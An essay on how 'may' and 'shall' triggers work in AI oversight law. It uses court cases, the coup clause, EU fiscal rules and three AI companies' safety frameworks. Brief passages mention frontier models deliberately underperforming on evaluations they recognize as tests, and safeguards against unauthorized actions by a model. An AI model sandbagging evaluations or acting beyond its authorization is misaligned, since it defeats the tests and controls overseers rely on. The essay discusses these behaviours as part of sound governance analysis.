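# Permissive and mandatory triggers in AI oversight powers

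## What "may" and "shall" mean in an oversight power

Lawmakers who set up an overseer for a dangerous technology usually use "may" or "shall" to specify what it does when danger appears. "The office may review the model" grants a permissive power, which the office can choose not to use. Replacing "may" with "shall" makes the review a mandatory duty. Bank supervisors, drug agencies and environmental regulators have worked under both kinds of clause for decades. Legislatures now face the same choice for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them.

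A developer about to release a model under the "may" clause cannot tell whether the office will review it, and might gamble that the office is too busy. Under "shall", the developer can expect a review and schedule the weeks it will take. A judge who hears a complaint that the office did nothing will usually find nothing to enforce under "may", but under "shall" will at least find a required act that the office omitted. The public can hope for a review under "may", but only "shall" gives people grounds to accuse the office of breaking the law if none takes place.

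An ordinary reader would take the two sentences that way and be roughly right. But courts have treated some "shall" clauses as optional and attached duties to some "may" clauses, usually because of the words around the verb.

### The seven parts of a trigger

A trigger is the condition that allows or obliges an overseer to act. In a working statute it comes with a good deal of machinery, which an invented clause can show:

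> If the Director finds that a frontier model poses a grave risk to public safety, the Director shall, within 30 days of the developer's notice of release, order the developer to withhold the model. If 30 days pass without an order, the developer may release it. The Secretary may waive an order in the national interest.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | In this clause |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Which fact or danger sets the trigger off | A grave risk to public safety |
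| Finding | Who formally judges that the condition holds | The Director |
| Verb | Whether the overseer may or shall act | "Shall" |
| Action | What the overseer then does | Orders the developer to withhold the model |
| Clock | How long the overseer has | 30 days from the developer's notice |
| Default on expiry | What happens if time runs out with no decision | The developer may release the model |
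| Exit | Who can waive, override or amend the obligation | The Secretary, in the national interest |

Some findings take more judgment than others, depending on how the condition is defined. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two definitions in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The first was numerical. Until an agency wrote a better definition, the order's reporting rules applied to any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a figure a developer can estimate before training starts. The second was based on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", and two competent people could disagree about whether a model meets that description. A numerical threshold leaves an official much less room to avoid a finding, but it is a proxy for danger, and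 as training methods improve, a dangerous model can fall below it.

A statute's default, or what happens if an agency does not act, gets less attention than its verb but can matter as much. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency set new computing thresholds to apply from January 1, 2027. If the agency adopted none in time, the bill's original thresholds would have stayed in force until it did. Under the invented clause above, by contrast, there is no rule unless the Director acts.

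A Director who would rather not act can avoid the duty in that clause. The duty to issue an order begins only "if the Director finds" a grave risk, and nothing obliges the Director to look for one. The Director can lawfully let the 30 days pass without a finding, after which the developer can release the model. The "shall" is in effect optional. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, makes the general point that people who work under a fixed rule still use their own judgment in "defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger". A drafter who wants the duty to hold has to add an earlier duty, so that the Director shall examine every model above a stated threshold and shall decide in writing, within the 30 days, whether it poses a grave risk. The drafter can also reverse the default, so that the model stays off the market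 if the Director makes no decision.

Suppose the clause instead said "may" and added that a Director who declines to make an order shall publish the reasons within 30 days. The Director would still be free to decline, but failing to publish reasons by the deadline would be a breach, and legislators, journalists and perhaps a judge could scrutinize any reasons given. This clause looks weaker on paper, but it could well constrain a reluctant official more than a "shall" that applies only after a finding nobody has to make.

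### Whom the duty binds

A single AI law can place duties on the developer, an outside auditor and the government. Suppose that the developer "shall" test its model, the auditor "shall" report on the tests, and a government office "may" act on the report. The developer and the auditor have no choice, but the law obliges nobody to stop a dangerous release. A minister could still truthfully call it a mandatory testing law. So anyone reading a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which is before the US Congress, needs to check whom each "shall" binds.

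Duties at the middle level tend to stop short of requiring anyone to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. An auditor's mandatory report is more useful if the official who receives it must respond than if that official may file it without acting.

### What American courts do about inaction

US food and drug law prohibited drug sellers from misbranding their products but did not require the regulator to act against every violation. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas argued that the drugs had not been approved for killing people. They asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put warnings on the labels, seize supplies and recommend prosecutions, but the agency refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts could not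 review that refusal. An agency's decision not to enforce is presumptively unreviewable because it involves weighing limited staff, the odds of success and competing priorities, which the agency understands better than a court does. The Court considered the prohibitions on sellers irrelevant to whether the agency had to take action against them.

The Court also pointed out that an agency's action gives judges something to review, whereas a refusal to act generally coerces nobody. A developer ordered to withhold a model could therefore normally challenge the order, while a citizen who wanted the order and did not get it would usually have no case. This gives an office that fears litigation one more reason for forbearance, which means choosing not to use a power even though the grounds for using it exist.

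Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. The Court's example was the labor statute in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). Under that statute, when a union member complained about a union election, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" and, on finding probable cause of a violation, "shall" bring a civil action. The duty to sue depended on a finding, as in the invented clause, but Congress had also made the investigation compulsory and defined fairly clearly what the Secretary was to look for, so a court could review a decision not to sue. The Court left open whether judges could intervene when an agency adopts a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have had courts review refusals to enforce like other agency decisions,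 with deference to an agency that was honestly rationing its resources.

An agency might try to avoid a mandatory duty by declining to make the finding that triggers it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall" set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that in its administrator's "judgment" contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. When petitioners asked it to regulate greenhouse gases, EPA replied that it lacked the authority. It added that, even if it had the authority, regulating now would be unwise because voluntary programs were under way and new rules might weaken the president's hand in climate negotiations with developing countries. The Court held that the word "judgment" was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text", and that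 EPA could not rely on reasons unrelated to the danger. EPA could decline to act if it concluded that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

The ruling applies to refusals to make rules, which the Court distinguished from refusals to enforce them because they are rarer, depend more on law than on facts, and must be explained publicly. Review is still "extremely limited", and the Court did not order EPA to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous. Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent (2007) focused on the discretion this leaves the agency. On the majority's own account, an agency can answer "yes", answer "no" or give a reasonable explanation for not deciding, and only "yes" triggers the duty. An AI office with a similar clause could not cite trade policy as its reason for leaving a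 model alone. It could perhaps say that the science of testing was too immature to support a judgment, which would often be plausible in AI. The law is also unsettled. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a 2014 appeals-court decision that let the FDA leave potentially dangerous animal drugs on the market, found that the Supreme Court had never given complete guidelines for reviewing inaction.

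Even when a duty plainly applies and the agency has plainly done nothing, a court can order only certain things. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) arose from off-road vehicles on federal land in Utah that Congress might one day designate as wilderness. Congress had directed the Bureau of Land Management to keep the land suitable for that designation, and environmental groups sued the Bureau for letting the vehicles damage it. The Court unanimously accepted that the goal was mandatory but dismissed the claim because the statute left the means to the Bureau. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suits against federal agencies, a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The Court reasoned that without this limit, judges would end up running agencies day to day.

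The Court gave the example of a telecommunications statute that required a regulator to issue certain rules within six months. A judge could order the regulator to issue the rules promptly but could not dictate their content. In an AI statute, "the office shall protect the public from dangerous models" would be close to unenforceable by this route. A court could enforce "the office shall decide within 30 days whether to permit release," but only by requiring a decision, and the office could comply by permitting the release.

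A specific "shall" addressed to a specific official can be less binding than it looks. The U.S. Supreme Court took the facts in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) from the complaint. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. When he took their three daughters one evening in June 1999, she contacted the police repeatedly, from about 7:30 p.m. until she went to the station at 12:50 a.m., and they told her to wait. At about 3:20 a.m. he arrived at the station and opened fire. The police killed him and found the girls' bodies in his truck. Colorado law provided that an officer "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce such an order and "shall arrest" a violator or, where arrest was impractical, seek a warrant.

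Seven of the nine justices held that this language did not make enforcement mandatory, because police discretion had long coexisted with statutes of this kind and a real mandate would need a stronger signal from the legislature. Gonzales also could not say exactly whether the statute had required an arrest, a warrant application, or every reasonable means of enforcement that night. The majority added that even a mandatory duty would not necessarily give any particular person a right to its performance, since a legislature may require officials to act for the benefit of the public at large. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought the obligation was quite precise and pointed to states where courts had read domestic-violence arrest laws as mandatory.

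*Castle Rock* does not apply directly to AI. The case concerned a constitutional claim about property rights, and the decision relied on a tradition of police discretion that a new AI office would not have. Its point about who holds the right applies more readily. A drafter who wants outsiders to be able to enforce an overseer's duty should name them and give them the right to sue.

### Powers coupled with duties in England

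English judges have also asked when a "may" carries an obligation. In *Julius v. Lord Bishop of Oxford & Anor* (1880), a Dr. Julius had complained that his rector departed from the authorized ritual of the Communion service. A statute provided that it "shall be lawful" for a bishop to set up an inquiry into such a complaint. The bishop declined, and the House of Lords held that the words gave him a power but no duty to use it. But Lord Cairns, in a passage that later courts repeatedly returned to, accepted that the nature of the authorized act, its purpose, or the position of the people it was meant to benefit "may couple the power with a duty".

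The House of Lords' *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968) went further. Dairy farmers in south-east England believed that the national milk board underpaid them, but they had no prospect of winning the argument there because other regions held the majority. The Agricultural Marketing Act 1958 provided for a committee of investigation, which had a duty to consider a complaint only "if the Minister in any case so directs". The Minister refused to direct it, and an official told the farmers that the Minister had "unfettered discretion". Lord Reid disagreed, reasoning that Parliament had conferred the discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act, and that a minister who used it to frustrate them was acting unlawfully. Refusing to give reasons would not have protected the Minister, because a court could infer from the circumstances that he was frustrating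 the Act. Lord Morris thought the same words "purely permissive" and noted that elsewhere in the Act, where Parliament wanted a duty, it had written "the Minister shall refer".

The 1958 Act also shows how publicity can put pressure on someone who holds a discretionary power. Once the committee reported, the Minister had to publish its conclusions "forthwith", though he remained free to do nothing about them. In a letter of May 1964, his officials explained that if the committee upheld the complaint he "would be expected to make a statutory order", and that he would have this in mind when deciding whether to refer the complaint. He was avoiding the finding because of the pressure that would follow from it. Lord Reid called fear of such embarrassment "plainly a bad reason".

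The court ordered the Minister to consider the farmers' complaint according to law, but did not require him to refer it to the committee or give them a higher price for milk. Eight days after the judgment, the Minister, Fred Peart, told the Commons that he was sending the complaint to the committee (Hansard, 1968). An English court might read a purpose into an AI office's "may" in the same way, if the statute's purpose were clear enough for the court to tell when the office was thwarting it.

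### When the promise is a company's own

AI developers also set triggers in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards or stops. A framework can contain all seven parts and as many uses of "shall" as any statute, but the developer typically writes the condition, makes the finding and controls the exit, and normally no court enforces any of it. A statute can give courts that role by obliging the company to follow what it has published. A regulator or customer can also bring a consumer-protection claim, arguing that the company misled people by advertising a safeguard it did not apply. Because that claim is about whether the statement was honest, the company might be able to answer it by correcting the statement without applying the safeguard. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using a contract as a step before legislation,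 with an outside supervisor who holds a written right to stop specified actions.

The Supreme Court has also declined to enforce public bodies' promises about their own conduct. The prisoners in *Chaney* relied on a policy statement in which the FDA described itself as "obligated" to investigate certain uses of drugs, but the Court did not hold the agency to it. In *Norton*, the Bureau wrote in its plan for one area that the area "will be monitored and closed if warranted", and the Court treated this as a projection that depended on money and priorities. It predicted that enforcing such plans would only lead the Bureau to write vaguer ones. A company that can rewrite its framework whenever it likes would have at least as strong a reason to make its commitments vaguer if they were enforced.

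## The arguments for a duty and for discretion

A company that loosens its safety framework just before an awkward release faces a problem that economists first worked out for governments. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that an official who chooses the best available policy at each moment can do worse than one who follows a rule, even with good information and good intentions, if people act now on what they expect the official to do later. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that discretion had previously seemed at least as good as any rule, because an official with discretion could always choose whatever a good rule would have prescribed.

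One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, but if houses did go up, it would rather pay for dams than let the houses flood. It can announce that it will never build dams, but builders can see that it will no longer want to keep that promise once the houses exist. So they build, and the army engineers follow with the dams. A law against building on the plain would have saved that cost. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once other people have acted.

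In the two-period version, people choose x₁ and then x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and then π₂, and S measures how well society does. An official who chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as settled. The best plan made in advance has to count an extra term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much people's early choices respond to the policy they expect later. The term in brackets is the value of that response to society, both directly and through what people do next. Discretion matches the best plan only if either is zero.

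For an office that may halt a dangerous model, x₁ is the developer's safety work during training and π₂ is the halt. A credible threat of a halt would make the developer do more of that work. But by release day the developer has spent its money, signed up customers and perhaps given investors a date. The office may then reasonably think that a fix after release would be better for everyone than a halt. A developer that expects this has less reason to do the safety work. A duty to halt, if developers believe in it, leads them to do more of that work well before anyone issues an order.

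*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers a good reply on behalf of discretion. It models a regulator and an AI company that learn about a technology's dangers by waiting and by scaling it up, which cannot be undone. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and either gains more than society if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. If the company stays below the cap, it does so because it benefits from caution, and society then benefits at least as much. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that worst-case guarantee that the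 regulator would never have reason to abandon, so it works without a binding promise.

So time inconsistency alone does not prove that lawmakers need to impose a duty. But the regulator in this model wants what society wants, faces a single company and can enforce its cap perfectly. The other arguments for duties concern regulators without those advantages.

### Blame, capture and competition

An official who halts a model will hear from its developer with a figure for lost revenue, even if the model was dangerous, because a disaster that never happened leaves no evidence. If the statute says the official "may" act, halting the model is a personal risk with no visible reward, but if it says "shall", the official can point to the statute. Supporters of duties usually cite regulators' forbearance toward failing American savings and loan associations in the 1980s.

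Fear of blame can also make officials more cautious. Critics have long complained that drug regulators are too cautious, because a harmful drug makes headlines while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. Whether blame would make an AI office more or less cautious probably depends on how easily people could trace a harm to a particular release. If criminals used a model to run thousands of small frauds, people might never connect the harm to the official who allowed the model's release.

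Regulated firms can gradually capture their regulator by lobbying, hiring former officials and shaping the wording of rules. Mehta (2026) warns of this in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes an early-warning system for AI modeled on bank regulation. A fixed duty leaves a friendly official with fewer favors to grant. It can also protect developers. Mehta worries about an overseer that punishes laboratories for falling out of political favor, and discretion makes such punishment easier to disguise. But firms can capture lawmakers too, and an industry that helps to write a weak duty may benefit from it for years.

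The argument AI companies make most often is about competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and that one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. A duty that covers every developer removes most of the disadvantage of pausing first, as long as each believes that the office will hold the others to it. Discretion makes that harder to believe, because one developer can argue for an exception and the next can cite it.

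The argument for a duty is weaker when the competition is between countries. A national statute may not apply to foreign developers, and an official with discretion can consider what a rival state would do during a halt. But officials could justify approving every release by saying that a rival will get there first.

### Stale thresholds, bad tests and gaming

The first argument for discretion is the speed of AI development. Mehta notes that AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas the credit cycles that bank regulators watch take years. A legislature that writes a danger threshold into law therefore has to guess what will be dangerous when the threshold is applied. Mehta proposes reporting categories that would be revised at least once a year, with an emergency route for new kinds of risk.

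Tests can also be wrong, and in AI the model itself can cause the error. Mehta cites research in which frontier models underperformed on evaluations that they recognized as evaluations. An office whose duty to act depended on a test score would not have to stop such a model, while an office with discretion could act on a suspicion.

Firms learn where the legal limit is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error how much risk to run under a legal limit. Compared with a vague rule, a clear, machine-readable one raised the share of firms that ended up just inside the limit from 36.7% to 41.1%, and raised an index of consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Letting the regulator adjust the threshold after seeing harm left that share almost unchanged, at 40.9%.

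He got better results by randomizing audits and letting the regulator intervene when harm appeared, even if a firm was within the limit. With the same expected audit budget, clustering fell to 38.0% and harm to 0.177. Most of the reduction in harm came from letting the regulator intervene, which adds a kind of discretion to a rule. He chose the firms' costs and payoffs rather than estimating them from any industry, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how large its effect would be in the real world.

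*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyzes AI licensing as a game in which a provider can combine evidence strategically to get around a requirement. For some requirements, a rule strict enough to prevent this would also deny a license to a provider that complies.

A duty also takes up staff time. An office that must decide every flagged case within 30 days will tend to put its evaluators on whichever file is closest to its deadline, even if a more worrying model that triggered no threshold is waiting. The Supreme Court had much the same concern in *Chaney*.

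Supporters of duties can accept most of these points and still want a duty. Lawmakers can require the office to examine every flagged model and permit it to examine any other. They can require yearly updates to the threshold and pay for enough evaluators. They can also limit gaming with a backstop, as bank regulators did. Banks that calculate their own risks had an incentive to choose flattering assumptions, so under the latest Basel standards, Mehta explains, their total cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. These measures don't eliminate false alarms, and each one would still force a halt under a strict duty to halt.

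### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show when false alarms matter more than an official's reluctance to act. Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 4 are dangerous. Each dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and halting any model would do 20. A test flags 3 of the 4 dangerous models and 10% of the 96 safe ones, or 9.6 on average.

An office with a duty must halt everything the test flags. An office with discretion looks more closely and clears half the false alarms, but it halts only a share *u* of the remaining flagged cases because of pressure, caution or lack of time.

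| | Duty | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models halted | 3 | 3*u* |
| Safe models halted | 9.6 | 4.8*u* |
| Harm averted | 3,000 | 3,000*u* |
| Cost of halts | 252 | 156*u* |
| Net benefit | 2,748 | 2,844*u* |

Discretion does better only if *u* is above 2,748 ÷ 2,844, or about 97%. Better judgment saves at most 96 units, and an overseer who even occasionally fails to act when it should loses more than that.

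If each dangerous model does only 100 units of harm, the duty nets 48 and discretion nets 144*u*, so discretion does better as long as the overseer issues more than a third of the halts. In general, for harm *H* the break-even share is (3*H* − 252) ÷ (3*H* − 156). At a harm of 84 the duty does no better than having no oversight, and below that it does worse. The case for a strict duty is therefore strongest where the feared harm is very large relative to the cost of waiting, and disagreements about "may" and "shall" for AI are often disagreements about that ratio.

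Two of the model's simplifications make discretion look better than it otherwise would. First, the model assumes that the overseer never clears a dangerous AI model by mistake. If the overseer wrongly clears one in ten of the flagged dangerous AI models, discretion nets at most 2,550 in the high-harm case, and the duty does better however diligent the overseer is. Second, the model applies the same *u* to every release, though pressure to approve is probably greatest for the most capable and valuable AI models.

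Other assumptions make the duty look better than it should. The calculation leaves out the chance that an overseer with discretion might catch the fourth dangerous model, which the test missed. In the high-harm case, that catch would be worth 980, about ten times what the overseer saves by clearing false alarms. The calculation also holds developers' behavior fixed, although a credible duty might lead them to do more safety work and a known threshold might lead them to game the test.

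The table also assumes that officials always perform a duty. If they perform it only 70% of the time, discretion is better in the high-harm case when *u* is above about 68%. The comparison then depends on how much more often officials act under "shall" than under "may". Officials sometimes act without being required to, as when a US order halted two Anthropic models in June 2026. They also sometimes fail to act when a statute seems to require it.

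### Withholding the finding: the US coup clause

Under a clause in American foreign-aid law, no money "shall be obligated or expended" on most direct aid to a government after the military deposes its duly elected leader in a coup. The wording looks strictly mandatory, but the clause sets no deadline or format for deciding that a coup has taken place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025).

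In July 2013, Egypt's military deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. Under US law, a finding that this was a coup would have cut off American aid of roughly $1.55 billion a year, $1.3 billion of it military, according to ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013). After about three and a half weeks of legal review, the State Department announced that it would not decide whether there had been a coup. "We have determined we're not going to make a determination," its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, told reporters in a briefing reproduced in Wittes's *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (2013). The department said that the law did not require it to decide, and that deciding would not be in the national interest.

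One of the reporters asked whether other armies would now be less afraid to remove elected presidents. The problem is the same as in the flood plain case. Before a coup, the threat to cut off aid might deter the generals. Once they are in power, the United States has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

A critic writing for the Council on Foreign Relations disliked the clause because it was inflexible, but thought the administration should have asked Congress for a waiver instead of ignoring the law. Congress later allowed conditional aid to Egypt despite the clause, starting in fiscal year 2014.

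As in Egypt, US officials avoided a coup finding in Honduras and Niger. In Honduras in 2009, the State Department said that the army's removal of the president was a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", and Congress later took the word "military" out of the clause's title. In Niger in 2010, the department suggested that the ousted president had overstayed his mandate and so was no longer duly elected. Officials suspended aid in both cases anyway, but without the finding they could restart programs when they chose. Under the clause, they would have had to wait until an elected government took office.

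The clause has also had effects. The Congressional Research Service lists eight countries where officials have applied it and seven examples where they did not, some of them arguable. Officials can also delay the finding. After soldiers seized power in Niger in July 2023, the United States waited more than two months to call it a coup, according to *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'Etat*.

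Since the 2023 fiscal year, Congress has let the Secretary of State waive the aid cut-off for individual programs by certifying to the appropriations committees that national security requires it. The first waiver, in 2024, covered maritime security aid to Gabon. A narrow waiver like this might make a duty easier to trigger, because officials have less reason to avoid declaring a coup if they can still save an essential program, but one use is too few to tell.

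### Lifting the penalty: the EU deficit rules

The European Union tried to fix a similar problem by changing what happens when nobody decides. Its members are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. When a country breaks the limit and fails to bring its deficit down, the European Commission recommends further steps, which can end in a fine. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, votes on these recommendations.

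In 2003 the Commission recommended that the Council find France's and Germany's efforts to cut their deficits inadequate and give both countries formal notice to cut them. The Council voted on November 25 but fell short of the required majority. It then adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold and relied on the two governments' own promises, and the Commission sued the Council.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had departed from its own rules and rewritten its earlier recommendations without a Commission proposal. But the Court also held that a failed vote was not a decision, so the Commission had nothing to challenge. The procedure could therefore lawfully stall whenever the Council could not find a majority.

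Lawmakers reversed that default in 2011. Previously, the Council could punish a country only if a majority voted to do so. Under the new regulation, according to the European Parliament's summary, a Commission recommendation that a country lodge a deposit worth 0.2% of its GDP would take effect unless a qualified majority of the Council voted it down within 10 days.

The first serious test came in 2016, when the Council found on July 12 that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action on their deficits. This finding legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine. On July 27 the Commission recommended canceling the fines, as the rules allowed, and in August the Council agreed, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016).

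The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) refers in its title to "imposing a fine on Portugal" but cancels the fine in its first article. The Council calculated the full fine at €358,738,200, found no exceptional economic circumstances to excuse it, and rejected Portugal's argument that a fine would interfere with correcting its deficit. The Council still canceled the fine, citing Portugal's earlier budget cuts and reforms and its new commitments.

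The 2011 reform worked to the extent that the finding was made and the Commission had to respond, and Portugal offered further budget measures while the fine was pending. But the pressure not to punish a member state moved to the next step where someone had a choice. Akkoc of Agence France-Presse reported that by 2024 the EU had never fined a country under the deficit procedure, partly for fear of political consequences and damage to the country's economy.

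A reform that year made the fines smaller and more gradual. The Council "may" now impose fines of up to 0.05% of GDP, payable every six months until the country acts, according to the Council of the European Union's *Excessive deficit procedure*, which listed ten open procedures in July 2026. The reasoning also seems sound for AI. If the only action a statute requires is to take a model away from millions of users, officials will look hard for a way around it, but they might carry out a duty to impose a two-week delay.

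The EU record also offers some support for discretion. According to Agence Europe (2026), the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, complained in March 2026 that the Commission was applying the rules too mechanically and neglecting wider economic conditions. The same regime had also drawn criticism for bending its rules.

### Designs between "may" and "shall"

Under **comply or explain**, the overseer can depart from a rule but must publish its reasons. Mehta proposes a version called "guided discretion", borrowed from bank regulators who track how fast credit is growing relative to GDP. A public index would track how fast frontier AI capabilities were growing. When it jumped, the overseer would have to respond publicly but would still decide how far to tighten safeguards. However, an official can comply by explaining badly or by giving the same explanation every time. Publishing reasons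 did not stop the cancellation of Portugal's fine, but anyone can read them and see how many of Portugal's arguments the Council had rejected.

Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the law treats a flagged model as dangerous and keeps it halted until the developer shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the model and most wants it released, and the halt stays in place if an official does nothing. In the high-harm example, suppose developers of half the wrongly flagged models rebut the presumption quickly, so that each of those halts costs 5 instead of 20. The net benefit is 3,000 − 156 − 24, or 2,820, compared with 2,748 under the strict duty. But the strict duty is better if the office also accepts rebuttals for more than about one in 40 of the flagged dangerous models, so the presumption is only worth having if the office can tell sound rebuttals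 from merely persuasive ones.

**Automatic expiry** can apply to a single halt or to the whole power. A halt that lapses after 30 days unless the office renews it is easier to issue, since the official is not committing to a permanent ban, and a mistaken one does limited damage. Stock exchanges impose similar temporary halts when prices fall past a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues like this example because people write the rule while they are calm. The risk is that an overseer under pressure lets the halt lapse without having to defend that decision. Expiry of the whole power, usually called a sunset clause, forces the legislature to vote on whether to keep it. Mehta wants one as protection against a government that inherits the system and abuses it. It would also give industry a scheduled vote at which to try to end the law.

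If an official would rather not investigate, a statute can let an outside body, perhaps an auditor or a national testing institute, require the office to open a review and reach a finding. In *Padfield*, such a referral right would have got the milk farmers' complaint to the committee without going through the Minister. The Congressional Research Service has likewise asked whether Congress or independent third parties should have a role in deciding whether a coup has occurred. The list of those who can refer has to be short, or rivals and campaigners could overwhelm the office with requests.

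Referral also needs a default outcome in case the body that receives it does not decide. The Commission referred France and Germany to the Council in 2003, and the procedure stopped there because the Council could not agree. An AI statute could avoid that by keeping a referred model off the market until the office decides.

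## Which steps company safety frameworks make binding

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework and later revised it. All three commit more firmly to testing and reporting than to stopping. OpenAI states the requirement to stop most clearly, Anthropic has replaced a general promise to pause with a narrow one, and Google DeepMind mainly describes which risks it will accept.

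Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | For the duty to delay: a model that could replace the company's researchers, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress | A "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "Tracked" or "Critical" capability level |
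| Finding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal group advises and management decides | The company's own assessment |
| Verb and action | "Will delay" development and deployment, in two situations | "Must have safeguards" before deployment at High; "halt further development" at Critical | Risk "will be deemed" acceptable if certain conditions hold |
| Clock | A report every 3 to 6 months; 30 days to publish on a riskier internal model | Tests before deployment | Assessment before a new model's first external release |
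| Default | Relevant releases need the officer's approval | The model waits for safeguards | Release waits for the assessment, unless the company judges it low-risk |
| Exit | The duty can lapse if Anthropic loses its lead | Weaker safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones | Comparison with other models, or a judgment that security is adequate |
| Amendment | The board approves, in consultation with a trust that helps govern the company | The company, sometimes on the internal group's recommendation | The company, after periodic reviews |

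### Duties to test and report

Anthropic's firmest duties are to publish. It "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release, covering what its models can do, which safeguards it has applied, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analyzed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish within 30 days of "determining" that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model. The obligation, like the invented Director's duty to halt, starts only when somebody makes the finding.

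OpenAI runs automated tests on every "covered" model before deployment. Covered models include every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, settles doubtful cases and can order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The finding "also reflects holistic judgment", so it does not depend on test scores alone. This helps if a model deliberately underperforms, but it also means that an outsider who has the scores cannot work out what the finding should have been.

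Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company believes that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may be approaching a critical level. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind must analyze the risk and prepare a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. The company can therefore change the threshold that requires it to act, although a threshold that is reached too early does need adjusting.

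### OpenAI's order to halt

OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity covers, for example, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, a model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for such a model even during development. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, its framework requires it to "halt further development".

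This resembles a statutory "shall", except that OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard, which Version 2 did not contain. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. But on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress.

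OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, and described the safeguards it needed against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company therefore made the awkward finding, which the State Department did not do over Egypt. But it was still working out what the Critical level required when it already had a model that would have to meet those requirements.

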